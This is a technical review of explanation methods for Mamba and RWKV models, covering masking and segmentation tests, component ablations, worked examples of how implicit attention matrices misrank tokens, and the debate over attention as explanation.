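Ali and colleagues also ran the activation and pruning tests on IMDB film reviews, using a Mamba model with 130 million parameters and the transformer BERT. Both were public models already fine-tuned to label reviews as positive or negative, and they were about equally accurate. Ali and colleagues reported the results as curves, without giving the areas under them, and judged Mamba-Attribution comparable to the transformer method or occasionally better. They plotted the models separately because their logits have different scales and the models respond differently to random changes in the text.

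Wolf and colleagues repeated this test with the full matrix and got better curves than with the S6-only matrix in both tasks. This agrees with the ARC-Easy results. In this test, the map comes from a CLS token that they appended to each review.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues provide far more data on text. They fine-tuned three sizes of Mamba on each of four datasets and calculated ΔA for the same methods as on ViM-S. The fine-tuned models reached accuracies between 89% and 95%. The datasets were SST-2, Medical BIOS (short biographies, labelled with one of five medical occupations), SNLI (pairs of sentences, labelled by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither) and Emotion (tweets, labelled with one of six emotions).

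| Dataset | Size | Gradient × Input | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Rollout | Mamba-Attribution | Basic LRP | MambaLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 130M | 0.08 | 1.38 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 1.19 | 0.88 | 1.98 |
| SST-2 | 1.4B | −0.11 | −0.38 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 1.25 |
| SST-2 | 2.8B | −0.04 | −0.68 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 1.16 |
| Medical BIOS | 130M | 0.20 | 1.66 | 1.30 | 2.23 | 3.13 | 2.22 | 3.91 |
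| Medical BIOS | 1.4B | −0.63 | −2.30 | 1.07 | 1.08 | 3.01 | 3.46 | 4.23 |
| Medical BIOS | 2.8B | −1.43 | −1.91 | 1.94 | 2.24 | 5.33 | 5.31 | 7.08 |
| SNLI | 130M | −0.04 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| SNLI | 1.4B | −0.04 | −0.69 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| SNLI | 2.8B | 0.08 | −0.75 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Emotion | 130M | −0.79 | 1.81 | 1.81 | 0.39 | 2.00 | 3.08 | 3.52 |
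| Emotion | 1.4B | −0.41 | −1.85 | 2.01 | 1.48 | 4.71 | 5.20 | 5.40 |
| Emotion | 2.8B | −1.53 | −4.23 | 4.31 | 0.53 | 3.85 | 5.09 | 5.64 |

MambaLRP comes first in all 12 rows, as it did on ViM-S. Its score ranges from 15% higher than Mamba-Attribution's on Emotion with the 1.4-billion-parameter model to more than three times as high on SST-2 with the largest model. Scores can't be compared between rows because each fine-tuned model has its own logit scale.

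Basic LRP beats Mamba-Attribution in nine of the 12 rows. On Emotion with the 1.4-billion-parameter model, it comes within 4% of MambaLRP. Much of MambaLRP's advantage over attention maps on text therefore comes from relevance propagation in general, and how much the Mamba-specific rules add depends on the task.

Adding gradients improves the attention maps more on text than on images. Mamba-Attribution beats rollout in 11 rows, often by a factor of two or more. The text models run in a single direction and, in this test, have only two to six classes, but it isn't clear whether either explains the difference. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues conclude that attention-based methods outperform purely gradient-based ones. That holds for Mamba-Attribution, which beats all three gradient methods in ten rows, but rollout beats Integrated Gradients in only six.

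SmoothGrad is competitive on the smallest model, where it beats Mamba-Attribution on SST-2, but it scores below zero on both larger models for every dataset. Its worst score, −4.23, is far from what chance would produce. Reversing a ranking reverses the sign of ΔA, so the reversed SmoothGrad ranking would score 4.23 and beat Mamba-Attribution. The rankings therefore contain real information in the wrong order, and the paper doesn't discuss why.

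Differences of a few hundredths in the table could be noise, since the paper gives no error bars and a random ranking scored −0.106 on SST-2 with the 1.4-billion-parameter model. Gradient × Input has the same printed score in that column. On Emotion with the smallest model, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients are both listed at 1.808. Either match could be a coincidence or a copying error, but MambaLRP's lead doesn't depend on these entries.

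The comparison with attention maps is also weaker for text than for images. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had to write their own text versions of rollout and Mamba-Attribution. Their models have no CLS token, so the researchers read the map from the last token's row. That token is part of the text, and rollout's identity matrix inflates its score, so the map may rank a final full stop near the top.

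One SST-2 sentence describes a scene as so disgusting that viewers may struggle to keep their lunch down. Every method gives "disgusting" a positive score, but MambaLRP concentrates relevance on "so" and "disgusting", whereas the gradient methods and rollout spread it over many other words. Since all the methods identify "disgusting", the gaps in their masking scores on sentences like this one must come largely from how they rank the other words.

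### RWKV

The evidence for RWKV comes from one experiment in an appendix. Wolf and colleagues took a model with 430 million parameters, fine-tuned its last layers to classify IMDB reviews, and appended a CLS token so they could read the attention map from it. They then ran the activation and pruning tests. They describe the results as comparable to those for Mamba and BERT, but publish only the curves.

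Maps that included the gate consistently gave better results than maps without it. Because the gate only scales whole rows, the improvement must come from how the method combines matrices. The gate gives more weight to channels that let more information through, and in a multi-layer map it also changes how much the mixing counts relative to the skip connection.

This is very little evidence, since it covers one model and one binary classification task, and the paper includes no gradient or LRP baseline for RWKV. On Mamba, such baselines showed that the S6-only attention maps could be improved. Comparing RWKV with Mamba and BERT can't replace these baselines, for the reasons Ali and colleagues give for plotting different models separately.

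Two details limit the result further. The test doesn't compare the simplified matrix, which ignores token shift for the values, with one that accounts for that shift, so it doesn't show whether the maps place credit one word too late. The model file that Wolf and colleagues link to is named RWKV-2, an early version of an architecture that has changed a good deal since.

### Newer models

*RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (2025), which introduced a later version of RWKV, found that omitting the special token that normally opens a text made some RWKV-7 models, especially small ones, significantly worse at predicting words. The paper suggests this happens because the model has trouble remembering the first token. The transformer Qwen2.5-0.5B was less sensitive. This finding would affect any masking test.

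A masking test on RWKV-7 would have to leave the opening token in place. Masking it could make the output fall sharply regardless of the text, and a map would then gain or lose points depending on where it ranked that token. If the prompt had no opening token, masking the first word might have a similar effect.

Masking tests of RWKV-6, RWKV-7 and hybrids of Mamba and ordinary attention layers are hard to find and may not exist. Hybrids would raise a new problem for rollout. The rows of Mamba's implicit matrix have no fixed sum, so one type of layer could dominate the map merely because its entries are larger.

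The most recent masking results for Mamba itself are Kakati and Puhan's from November 2026, for VMamba, which scans an image in four directions. *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, published a month earlier, found few studies that thoroughly examine explanation methods for Mamba.

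## The segmentation test and its results

The segmentation test compares a relevance map with a hand-drawn mask of the object in the photo. Unlike masking tests, which score the map by how the model's output changes, it doesn't require rerunning the model. Papers on implicit attention report it alongside the masking scores, although by Jacovi and Goldberg's standard it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

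### From a relevance map to a score

The masks come from *ImageNet Auto-annotation with Segmentation Propagation* (Guillaumin, Küttel and Ferrari, 2014), which is mainly about outlining objects automatically in about 500,000 photos. Researchers now test relevance maps on a much smaller set, ImageNet-Segmentation, which has 4,276 photos from 445 categories.

Chefer and colleagues describe the procedure, which both Mamba papers follow. It has three steps:

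1. Enlarge the grid of patch scores to the size of the photo by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest patch scores.
2. Mark every pixel above the map's mean value as object and the rest as background.
3. Compare the marked pixels with the mask.

Each ViM-S patch is 16 pixels wide, so the enlarged map can't follow a thin object such as a flagpole closely.

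Pixel accuracy is the percentage of pixels on which the map and the mask agree. It can be misleading when the object is small. If the object fills a tenth of the photo, a map that marks nothing is 90% accurate. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) reduces this problem by scoring the object and the background separately and averaging the two:

$$
\mathrm{mIoU} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP+FN}\right) .
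$$

$TP$ and $FP$ are the numbers of marked pixels on the object and on the background, respectively. $FN$ and $TN$ are the corresponding numbers of unmarked pixels.

Mean average precision (mAP) doesn't need a cut-off. Each photo's pixels are ranked from most to least relevant. For each object pixel, one computes the proportion of pixels up to and including that pixel that belong to the object. The average of these proportions is the photo's average precision. For a ranking of object, object, background, object, the proportions are 1, 1 and 3/4, which average 0.92. mAP is the mean of the average precision over the photos.

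Suppose a photo has 100 patches, 40 of which show a dog, and the model recognises the dog from the eight patches on its face. The table lists scores for five possible maps, counting patches instead of pixels.

| Map | Object patches marked | Background patches marked | Accuracy | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the dog | 36 | 9 | 87% | 0.77 |
| The face only | 8 | 0 | 68% | 0.43 |
| A fixed shape in the centre | 30 | 15 | 75% | 0.59 |
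| A coin toss for each patch | 20 | 30 | 50% | 0.33 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 60% | 0.30 |

The map that covers most of the dog scores 36/49 for the object and 51/64 for the background. The face map scores 8/40 and 60/92. The face map contains exactly the patches the model used and no background, but it scores far lower because it leaves out 32 of the dog's patches.

Chefer and colleagues call the segmentation test a general case of the Pointing Game, a simpler test of whether the map's highest point falls on the object. The face map would pass that simpler test, and it loses points on segmentation only because the segmentation test requires the map to cover the whole object.

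The fixed shape doesn't depend on the photo or the model, yet in this example it scores much higher than the face map. Guillaumin and colleagues used a segmentation tool started from the image centre as one of their baselines, but neither Mamba paper reports the score of a fixed or random map, so it's hard to know how much of a score of 50 or 60 comes from where objects usually appear in photos.

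### The effect of the cut-off

Because the cut-off is the mean, mIoU depends on how the relevance scores are spread out as well as on their order. Suppose a map gives eight object patches a relevance of 10, another 28 a relevance of 1, and every other patch 0. The mean is 1.08, so only the eight highest patches pass, and mIoU is 0.43. Taking the square root of every score keeps the order but lowers the mean to 0.53, so all 36 patches with nonzero scores pass and mIoU rises to 0.92.

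Both maps have the same average precision, and a masking test would also score them the same. A few high peaks are therefore enough to lower a map's mIoU, even if the map ranks nearly all of the object above the background. This puts methods that produce sparse maps at a disadvantage. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues describe MambaLRP's maps as sparse, and the LRP-based map in Ali and colleagues' comparison scored 49.98, below Mamba-Attribution's 54.24.

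In the text version of this test, Chefer and colleagues compared BERT's relevance maps with passages that people had marked as the reasons for a film review's label. They counted the top 10 to 80 tokens instead of applying a threshold, which they said "may benefit some methods over others". The same concern applies to images, though using mAP partly addresses it. The Mamba papers don't include the text version.

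### Scores for the implicit attention maps

All three measures in the table are percentages, and higher is better. "Attribution" means Mamba-Attribution for ViM-S and Chefer and colleagues' method for DeiT-S, the transformer of similar size.

| Map | Model and matrix | Pixel accuracy | mAP | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | ViM-S, S6-only | 67.64 | 74.88 | 45.09 |
| Raw attention | ViM-S, full | 67.66 | 80.00 | 47.28 |
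| Raw attention | Transformer | 59.69 | 77.25 | 36.94 |
| Rollout | ViM-S, S6-only | 71.01 | 80.78 | 51.51 |
| Rollout | ViM-S, full | 76.40 | 83.90 | 58.48 |
| Rollout | Transformer | 66.84 | 80.34 | 47.85 |
| Attribution | ViM-S, S6-only | 74.72 | 81.70 | 54.24 |
| Attribution | ViM-S, full | 79.60 | 86.40 | 62.51 |
| Attribution | Transformer | 79.26 | 84.85 | 60.63 |

The full matrix scores highest on every measure for every type of map. In mIoU, it beats the S6-only matrix by 2.2 points for raw attention, 7.0 for rollout and 8.3 for attribution. Rollout and attribution multiply all the layers' matrices, so improvements in each layer may build up, whereas raw attention only averages the matrices.

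For raw attention, the full matrix raises mAP by five points but leaves pixel accuracy unchanged. Apparently it ranks the pixels better, but most of the improvement disappears when the cut-off is applied.

Both matrices explain the same model, so the gap between their scores comes from the maps. The comparison with the transformer is much less reliable. For attribution, the lead over the transformer's maps is only 1.9 points of mIoU and 0.3 points of pixel accuracy, though Wolf and colleagues emphasise that their maps score higher on all measures.

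The choice of transformer can change the score by more than that. Chefer and colleagues measured an mIoU of 55.42 for rollout on ViT-base, a larger model, compared with 47.85 for rollout on DeiT-S. Their attribution method reached 61.95 on ViT-base, about half a point below the best Mamba score. A small lead over one transformer therefore isn't good evidence that Mamba's maps are better than those of transformers in general.

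With the S6-only matrix, Mamba led the transformer on mIoU for raw attention and rollout but trailed it by 6.4 points for attribution. Ali and colleagues wrote in one sentence that Mamba also led for attribution, but their table contradicts this. Elsewhere they acknowledged that the transformer method scored highest and that Mamba-Attribution might need further adjustment. The full matrix closed the 6.4-point gap.

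Ali and colleagues also judged by eye that Mamba's maps were "often more complete" than the transformer's. More complete maps tend to get a higher mIoU, but they are better explanations only if the model used the whole object.

There are no segmentation results for RWKV in either paper. Wolf and colleagues mention vision versions of such models only as future work.

### Which parts of the Mamba block raise the score

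Wolf and colleagues also left parts of the block out of the full matrix and recomputed the attribution maps, without changing the model.

| Matrix | Pixel accuracy | mAP | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 79.60 | 86.40 | 62.51 |
| Without the activation | 79.32 | 86.22 | 62.41 |
| Without the gate | 75.11 | 80.12 | 55.78 |
| S6 only | 72.39 | 80.09 | 53.19 |
| Without the convolution | 70.01 | 78.87 | 50.64 |

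Removing the convolution lowers mIoU by 11.9 points and removing the gate lowers it by 6.7. Removing the activation changes almost nothing.

The S6-only matrix scores 53.19 here but 54.24 in the main comparison, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. If an unexplained detail can move the score by a point, the activation's effect of 0.1 is too small to interpret, but the effects of the gate and the convolution are much larger than a point. In their own code, Ali and colleagues refer readers to the later paper's code for the segmentation experiment.

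The last two rows are surprising because the matrix without the convolution scores lower than S6 alone on all three measures, even though it also includes the gate and the activation. Adding the gate raises the score by 6.7 points when the matrix includes the convolution, but adding the gate and the activation together lowers it by 2.6 points when the convolution is missing.

Wolf and colleagues conclude that all the components are important. The full matrix scores highest, but the scores of the incomplete matrices don't consistently rise as components are added. A higher mIoU therefore isn't enough to show that one incomplete matrix captures more of the layer's computation than another. mIoU could still be sensitive to accuracy, because adding a component can move a matrix further from the full one if the simpler matrix's omissions happen to offset each other.

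The convolution may also help by filling gaps in the highlighted region, since Wolf and colleagues observed that it smooths the matrices. This benefit would have little to do with faithfulness.

For example, an object might cover patches 3 to 8 in a row of ten. If the S6 matrix gives a weight of 1 to patches 3, 5 and 7 and 0 to the others, the mIoU is 0.54. Adding a convolution that averages each patch with the one before it moves half of each weight back by one patch, so patches 2 to 7 all have a weight of 0.5. The map now covers five of the six object patches and one background patch, and its mIoU rises to 0.66.

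If the model blends neighbouring patches in this way, the smoother map is also more accurate. But blurring a map with an arbitrary filter could raise mIoU just as well. Wolf and colleagues don't report a control that blurs the S6-only maps by a similar amount, which would show how much of the 11.9 points blurring alone recovers.

### Maps as labels for training

A segmentation model normally learns from photos in which people have labelled every pixel, which is slow and expensive. Weakly supervised segmentation needs only image-level labels, such as "this photo contains a dog". Researchers train a classifier on those labels, then use its relevance maps as approximate masks, called pseudo-labels, to train the segmentation model.

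The usual maps for this purpose are class activation maps, which highlight the regions relevant to the classifier's prediction of a given class. Wolf and colleagues compared them with full-matrix Mamba-Attribution on Pascal VOC 2012, a set of photos with 20 object classes. They fine-tuned ViM-S and DeiT-S on the image-level labels under the same conditions and measured how well the pseudo-labels matched the true masks. They also included ToCo, a specialised method that trains a transformer in several phases with extra objectives to improve its activation maps.

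The scores are mIoU in percent. They are averaged over the 20 object classes and the background, so they aren't comparable with those on ImageNet-Segmentation.

| Class | Mamba-Attribution, ViM-S | Class activation maps, DeiT-S | ToCo, DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| All classes | 52.11 | 35.99 | 61.10 |
| Aeroplane | 77.33 | 17.53 | 56.49 |
| Bird | 70.88 | 14.49 | 76.80 |
| Person | 64.94 | 64.82 | 59.51 |
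| Cat | 48.25 | 61.32 | 76.75 |
| Dog | 20.76 | 55.27 | 71.04 |

Mamba-Attribution beats the ordinary class activation maps by 16 points overall without any training aimed at better masks, which is a good result for a method designed to explain predictions. It trails ToCo by nine points overall but beats it on aeroplanes and people.

The comparison changes both the model and the map method, so some of the 16 points could come from ViM-S itself, although Wolf and colleagues say the shared training conditions isolate the effect of their method. Testing class activation maps on ViM-S, or Chefer and colleagues' method on DeiT-S, would separate the two effects. In this experiment, Wolf and colleagues also measure only the quality of the pseudo-labels and don't train a segmentation model on them.

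A map can be useful for labelling without being faithful. Someone who needs dog masks wants every patch of the dog, including the parts the classifier ignored. Extending each map to the nearest strong edges in the photo could improve the pseudo-labels, but it would add no information about the classifier. ToCo improves the pseudo-labels by training the model differently. Its maps may well be faithful to the resulting model, but its score isn't evidence that they are.

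The very low mIoU for dogs, 20.76, illustrates the problem. ViM-S might recognise dogs mainly by their faces, in which case a faithful map would cover little of the body and score low, or the map might be unfaithful. Masking the dogs' faces and bodies separately would help to distinguish these possibilities.

### When the model relies on the background

The main objection to the segmentation test is that classifiers don't always rely on the object. If a model recognises sheep by the grass around them, a faithful map will highlight the grass, and the test will count those pixels as errors. A map that wrongly ignores the grass will score better.

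Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found a likely example in ViM-S. In one ImageNet photo, MambaLRP assigned relevance to a watermark in Chinese characters, which suggests that ViM-S had learned to associate such watermarks with the class. The other methods, including rollout and Mamba-Attribution, highlighted the watermark only partly or not at all.

Suppose the model in the 100-patch example relies on eight patches of the object and eight patches of watermark. A map that marks exactly those 16 patches has an mIoU of 0.37, barely better than deciding each patch by coin toss. A map that marks only the object, in full, has a perfect score of 1, although it omits half of the patches the model used and includes 32 that it did not use.

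The evidence that ViM-S used the watermark comes from MambaLRP's own map. MambaLRP's strong masking scores make the map credible, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues don't report the direct test of masking the watermark and rerunning the model. They also rely partly on plausibility when they praise MambaLRP for highlighting an elephant's tusks, or for keeping the highlighting on a wild boar in a photo with several objects.

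Wolf and colleagues suggest that the high segmentation scores make their maps promising for reducing background bias in classifiers. This use requires a map to reveal the background when the model relies on it. A high average mIoU doesn't establish that the maps do this, because a map that always outlined the object would score perfectly but be useless for the task.

Misclassified photos raise a similar problem. ViM-S gets about one in five ImageNet test photos wrong. If it labels a photo of a dog on a sofa as "sofa", a faithful map would probably highlight the sofa, but the mask covers the dog.

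A method can even do well without access to the classifier. Guillaumin and colleagues' automatic segmentation is accurate for a wide range of ImageNet classes, so its outlines would probably score well if submitted as relevance maps for ViM-S. The outlines would be the same for every classifier, including one with random weights.

### The case for the test

Ali and colleagues justify the test by saying that one can expect an effective explanation method to produce reasonable outlines of the foreground. For the reasons above, this is too strong a claim about single photos, but it's more reasonable as an average over thousands. ViM-S classifies about 80% of ImageNet photos correctly into one of 1,000 classes, many of them closely related. Grass and sky alone aren't enough to distinguish dog breeds, so most of the information must come from the objects. A method whose maps usually highlight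 the background is therefore probably faulty.

The test is therefore good at catching large localisation errors. The code might, for example, read the wrong row of the matrix, or remove the wrong position when dropping the CLS token from the middle of the sequence. Half of the patches could then appear one place away from where they belong. Comparing thousands of maps with masks would probably reveal the more serious of such mistakes, and looking at the worst maps would help to find the cause.

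The test also avoids some weaknesses of masking. The model sees only intact photos, so no one has to choose a fill or worry about unfamiliar inputs. The test needs little compute, because each photo requires only one map and no further runs of the model.

Both maps explain the same model, so the full matrix's 8.3-point advantage can't come from a difference in how ViM-S uses the background. The full-matrix maps match the objects better, and if ViM-S mostly relies on the objects, some of that improvement is probably because the maps more accurately identify what the model used. The rest could come from smoother maps that cover parts of the object the model didn't use.

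The masks could also help check the assumption that ViM-S relies on the objects. For each photo, one could blank out everything outside the mask and see whether the prediction stays the same, then blank out only the object and see whether the prediction changes. If a photo passes both checks, the model probably relies on the object, and a map that highlights mainly background is more clearly wrong. This would bring back the problem of choosing a fill, and it wouldn't show which part of the object the model used. Neither Mamba paper selects its photos this way, so their averages mix photos where the mask is a fair guide to the model's evidence with photos where it isn't.

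## Why an exact matrix can still misrank tokens

If a Mamba layer's output equals $H$ times its input, $H$ is exact, but this guarantees only that the tokens' contributions add up to the right output for that input. Because the weights in $H$ depend on the tokens, an entry need not give the influence of one token on one output. Ali and colleagues describe the entries of the S6 matrix as giving this influence. That description would be correct for a linear layer with fixed weights, where changing $x_j$ changes $y_i$ by a fixed multiple of that change, whatever the other tokens are.

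### Many matrices give the same output

Take one channel and three tokens with inputs 5, 0.1 and 1. The decay is 0.1 at token 2 and 0.9 at token 3, and all read and write weights are 1. The last row of the matrix is (0.09, 0.9, 1), and the last output is

$$0.09 \cdot 5 + 0.9 \cdot 0.1 + 1 \cdot 1 = 0.45 + 0.09 + 1 = 1.54 .$$

The rows (0.1, 0.4, 1), (0.308, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1.54) also give 1.54, although the second attributes the whole output to token 1 and the third attributes it to token 3. A single output puts one constraint on the three weights, which leaves two free. In ViM-S, a row has 197 weights, so 196 are free.

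The published matrix follows the steps of the recurrence, which is a good reason to prefer it to these arbitrary alternatives. But it still involves a choice, because a Mamba block multiplies the output of S6 by a gate, and both depend on the input. Writing the product as a matrix times the input requires choosing which factor to hold constant and which to expand.

Wolf and colleagues hold the gate constant and expand S6 to get $H$. One could also hold the output of S6 constant and expand the gate. The resulting matrix would reproduce the same output, apart from biases. But the layer computes the gate at each position from the token at that position alone, so all entries between different tokens would be zero, and the CLS row would give every patch a score of zero.

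Suppose a gate value of 2 at token 3 doubles the output in the example to 3.08. The table shows how three rules divide it.

| Rule | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate held constant, as in $H$ | 0.90 | 0.18 | 2.00 |
| S6 output held constant | 0 | 0 | 3.08 |
| Relevance split equally between the two | 0.45 | 0.09 | 2.54 |

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested LRP rules on ViM-S and measured a ΔA of 3.592 for the first rule and 4.715 for the third. They didn't test holding the S6 output constant, because the S6 branch is the one that captures long-range dependencies.

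This comparison tests splitting the gate's credit only within LRP. The published maps from $H$ combine channels and layers differently, so the result doesn't show that splitting the credit would improve them too.

The difference between 3.592 and 4.715 probably builds up over many layers. In the last layer, equal splitting halves every patch's score without changing the patches' order. In earlier layers, holding the gate constant sends all of a block's relevance through S6, which spreads it over other positions. Equal splitting keeps half of that relevance at its original position, so the final map may be less blurred.

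### Masking a token changes the weights of others

Without the gate, token 2 supplies only 0.09 of the output of 1.54. But its decay of 0.1 also removes most of token 1 from the state. Suppose a masking test replaces token 2 with a filler that has a value of 0 and a decay of 0.9. The output becomes

$$0.9 \cdot 0.9 \cdot 5 + 0 + 1 = 5.05 .$$

Removing token 2 raises the output by 3.51, even though the token's own contribution is a positive 0.09. The removal eliminates that 0.09 but also increases token 1's contribution by 3.60.

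| Token | Input | Entry in $H$ | Contribution | Change in output when masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.09 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | +3.51 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The contributions of tokens 1 and 3 exactly predict the effect of masking them, because no token precedes token 1 and the filler happens to have the same decay as token 3. The prediction for token 2 would also be right if the filler had a decay of 0.1. Multiplying an entry of $H$ by its input therefore gives the effect of removing a token's value while keeping its decay. A masking test normally can't isolate this effect, because the model computes a new decay from the filler.

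The result also depends on the filler. If the filler had a decay of 0.12 instead of 0.9, masking token 2 would leave the output at 1.54. The error can also go the other way. If token 2 had a decay of 0.9 and the filler had a decay of 0.1, masking token 2 would lower the output from 5.14 to 1.45, although the token would still contribute only 0.09.

In longer sequences, a single token's decay affects many entries. For a one-directional scan of 197 tokens, the matrix has 19,503 entries on or below the diagonal. The middle token's column contains 99 of them, but that token's decay is a factor in 9,702 others. S6 also computes the decay, write and read parameters from all the channels, while each channel's matrix multiplies only that channel's input. A token whose value is zero in one channel therefore contributes nothing to that channel's output through its column, even if its decay erases everything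 the channel had stored.

The effect on a masking score depends on how a map uses the matrix. The next table gives the outputs with zero, one, two and three tokens masked.

| Ranking by | Order | Most relevant first | Least relevant first | ΔA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry in $H$ | 3, 2, 1 | 1.54, 0.54, 4.05, 0 | 1.54, 1.09, 1, 0 | −0.83 |
| Contribution | 3, 1, 2 | 1.54, 0.54, 0.09, 0 | 1.54, 5.05, 1, 0 | 1.81 |
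| Size of the change when masked alone | 2, 3, 1 | 1.54, 5.05, 4.05, 0 | 1.54, 1.09, 0.09, 0 | −2.64 |

Although $H$ is exact, ranking tokens by its entries, as raw attention does, scores worse than the average random order. Multiplying the entries by the inputs fixes most of the problem. The best possible order is 1, 3, 2, with a ΔA of 2.64.

Ranking tokens by the size of their true effect scores worst because it puts token 2 first. Token 2 suppresses the output, and ΔA is higher when such tokens are ranked last. A map that left out the sign could therefore identify the most influential token correctly and still score very poorly.

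### Rollout across layers

Leaving the linear projections out of $H$ is reasonable for describing how one layer mixes tokens. But whether the next layer passes on a token's contribution can depend on which channel receives it.

Suppose each layer has two channels, A and B, all inputs are 1, and there are no skip connections. In the first layer's output at the last position, token 1 contributes 3 to channel A and token 2 contributes 1 to channel B. The second layer multiplies channel A by 0 and channel B by 2. If the projection between the layers leaves the channels unchanged, token 1 contributes nothing to the final output and token 2 contributes 2. If the projection swaps the channels, token 1 contributes 6 and token 2 contributes nothing.

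Rollout gives the same map in both cases. Its averaged weights are 1.5 and 0.5 in the first layer and 1 in the second, so the tokens score 1.5 and 0.5. With the channels unswapped, the token that rollout ranks first has no effect.

Rollout also leaves out the input values. Pitorro and Treviso's contribution vectors include them within a layer, but combining these vectors across layers requires further assumptions.

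The operations between layers are also nonlinear. For a single input, treating each activation and normalisation as a constant factor and keeping every channel and projection gives an exact description of the whole network apart from its biases. LRP with a constant gate does roughly this. But masking a token changes those factors and the vectors from which later layers compute their decays, so every later matrix can change. Even an exact product of all the layers would have the same problem as the three-token example, and it could occur in more places.

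Average attention weights can be nearly identical even when a model's outputs differ. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies prompts that tell a language model not to use a particular word. Among the prompts with the strongest pull towards the word, average attention to its mention in the instruction was 0.011 when the model used the word anyway and 0.012 when it didn't. Attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. The different outcomes could come from the values, later processing, or individual heads whose differences the average hides. The paper cautions that attention weights describe how information is routed rather than how it is used.

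### The debate over attention as explanation

The dispute about whether attention explains a model's predictions began before Mamba. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested recurrent text models with an attention layer on top. They argued that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of importance, and that replacing them with very different weights should change the prediction.

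"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found only weak agreement between attention weights and other measures of a word's importance. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, and the correlation with the effect of removing each word was about 0.30. The paper also showed that the weights could be replaced without changing the prediction. In one negative review, the model's attention highlighted "waste", but weights that highlighted "was" gave practically the same output.

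Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that a model computes attention weights with parameters it learned together with all its others, so weights chosen separately for each review don't describe a model that anyone could have trained. They also argued that the existence of another explanation doesn't make the one from attention wrong.

They then trained complete models to make the same predictions with different attention. This was possible for some datasets, though it was harder than changing the weights one review at a time. On film reviews, one such model had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original, even though its attention was very different.

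To test whether the original weights were more informative than the alternatives, Wiegreffe and Pinter used each set as fixed weights in a simpler model that processes every word separately. The original weights gave an F1 score of 0.905, uniform weights 0.863 and the alternative weights 0.700. The trained attention therefore contained useful information about which words mattered. However, weights that help a second model may not faithfully explain the first. On one medical dataset, the alternative weights also did just as well as the originals.

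Jain and Wallace's argument from alternative weights is stronger for Mamba, which has no softmax to rule out rows such as (0.308, 0, 0). But their experiment is also harder to repeat on Mamba, because they measured the distance between attention patterns with a formula for probability distributions. That formula would work on RWKV's matrix before the gate, where the weights in each row are positive and sum to one, but Mamba would need a different measure.

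Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies here, since no single entry of Mamba's matrix can be changed alone. Changing the decay at one token changes every entry that spans that token. Many alternative matrices are therefore irrelevant, because the layer could never produce them. But this also undermines the claim that an entry measures a token's influence, because if one entry can't change without thousands of others changing, the effect of changing a token can't be found in one entry.

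The mixing problem also applies to Mamba. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent encoder with one that processed each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. They suspect that the recurrent encoder had blended the words before attention weighted them. Mamba blends tokens in every layer, so its deeper matrices weight tokens that are already blended, with or without a softmax.

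The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients aren't ground truth and that several explanations may be plausible. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their alternative models should worry anyone looking for one true, faithful interpretation, and they conclude that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. The debate is unlikely to end soon, according to the 2023 survey *Explainability for Large Language Models*.

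In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) see no reason to prefer attention over methods designed to score input tokens if the goal is a faithful score for each token. Their objection is even stronger for Mamba, because its attention weights have to be constructed, while a transformer computes its own anyway, and because MambaLRP was faster and better in the masking tests. The best remaining case for the matrices is that they describe which tokens interact within a layer, which a single list of input scores doesn't.

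### When an inexact map is good enough

Maps from implicit attention can still be useful, because a map can leave out part of the computation and still rank most tokens well. The masking tests measure how well it ranks them on particular models and data. Wolf and colleagues accept that attention isn't inherently explanatory and reasonably base their case on test results.

An exact decomposition doesn't always produce a better map. Pitorro and Treviso's method is approximate because of the SiLU activation, so they trained a version of Mamba-2 without that activation, for which the method is exact. They then compared its maps with reference word alignments in German-to-English translation. The alignment error was 0.46 for both the exact version and a model that kept SiLU and had continued pretraining. Removing the approximation error didn't improve the result, although this test measures agreement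 with expected alignments rather than faithfulness.

MambaLRP is a stronger example. It leaves out the influence that made token 2 so important above, and when Rezaei Jafari and colleagues included that influence in the gradients, its score on ViM-S fell almost to zero.

The likely reason is that a gradient describes a function only locally, as Ali, Schnake and colleagues point out for transformers. For a state coordinate with $A = -1$, Mamba's decay is

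$$\bar A = e^{-\mathrm{softplus}(z)} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{z}},$$

where $z$ is a linear function of the token. Token 2's decay of 0.1 corresponds to $z = 2.2$. Gradient × Input then assigns −0.89 to its effect on the decay. Setting $z$ to 0 would actually raise the output by 1.80, and changing the decay to the filler's 0.9 would raise it by 3.60.

The estimate gets worse as the reset becomes more complete, because the gradient approaches zero. At $z = 7$, the decay is about 0.001 and its curve is almost flat, so Gradient × Input gives only −0.03. Setting $z$ to 0 would raise the output by about 2.25.

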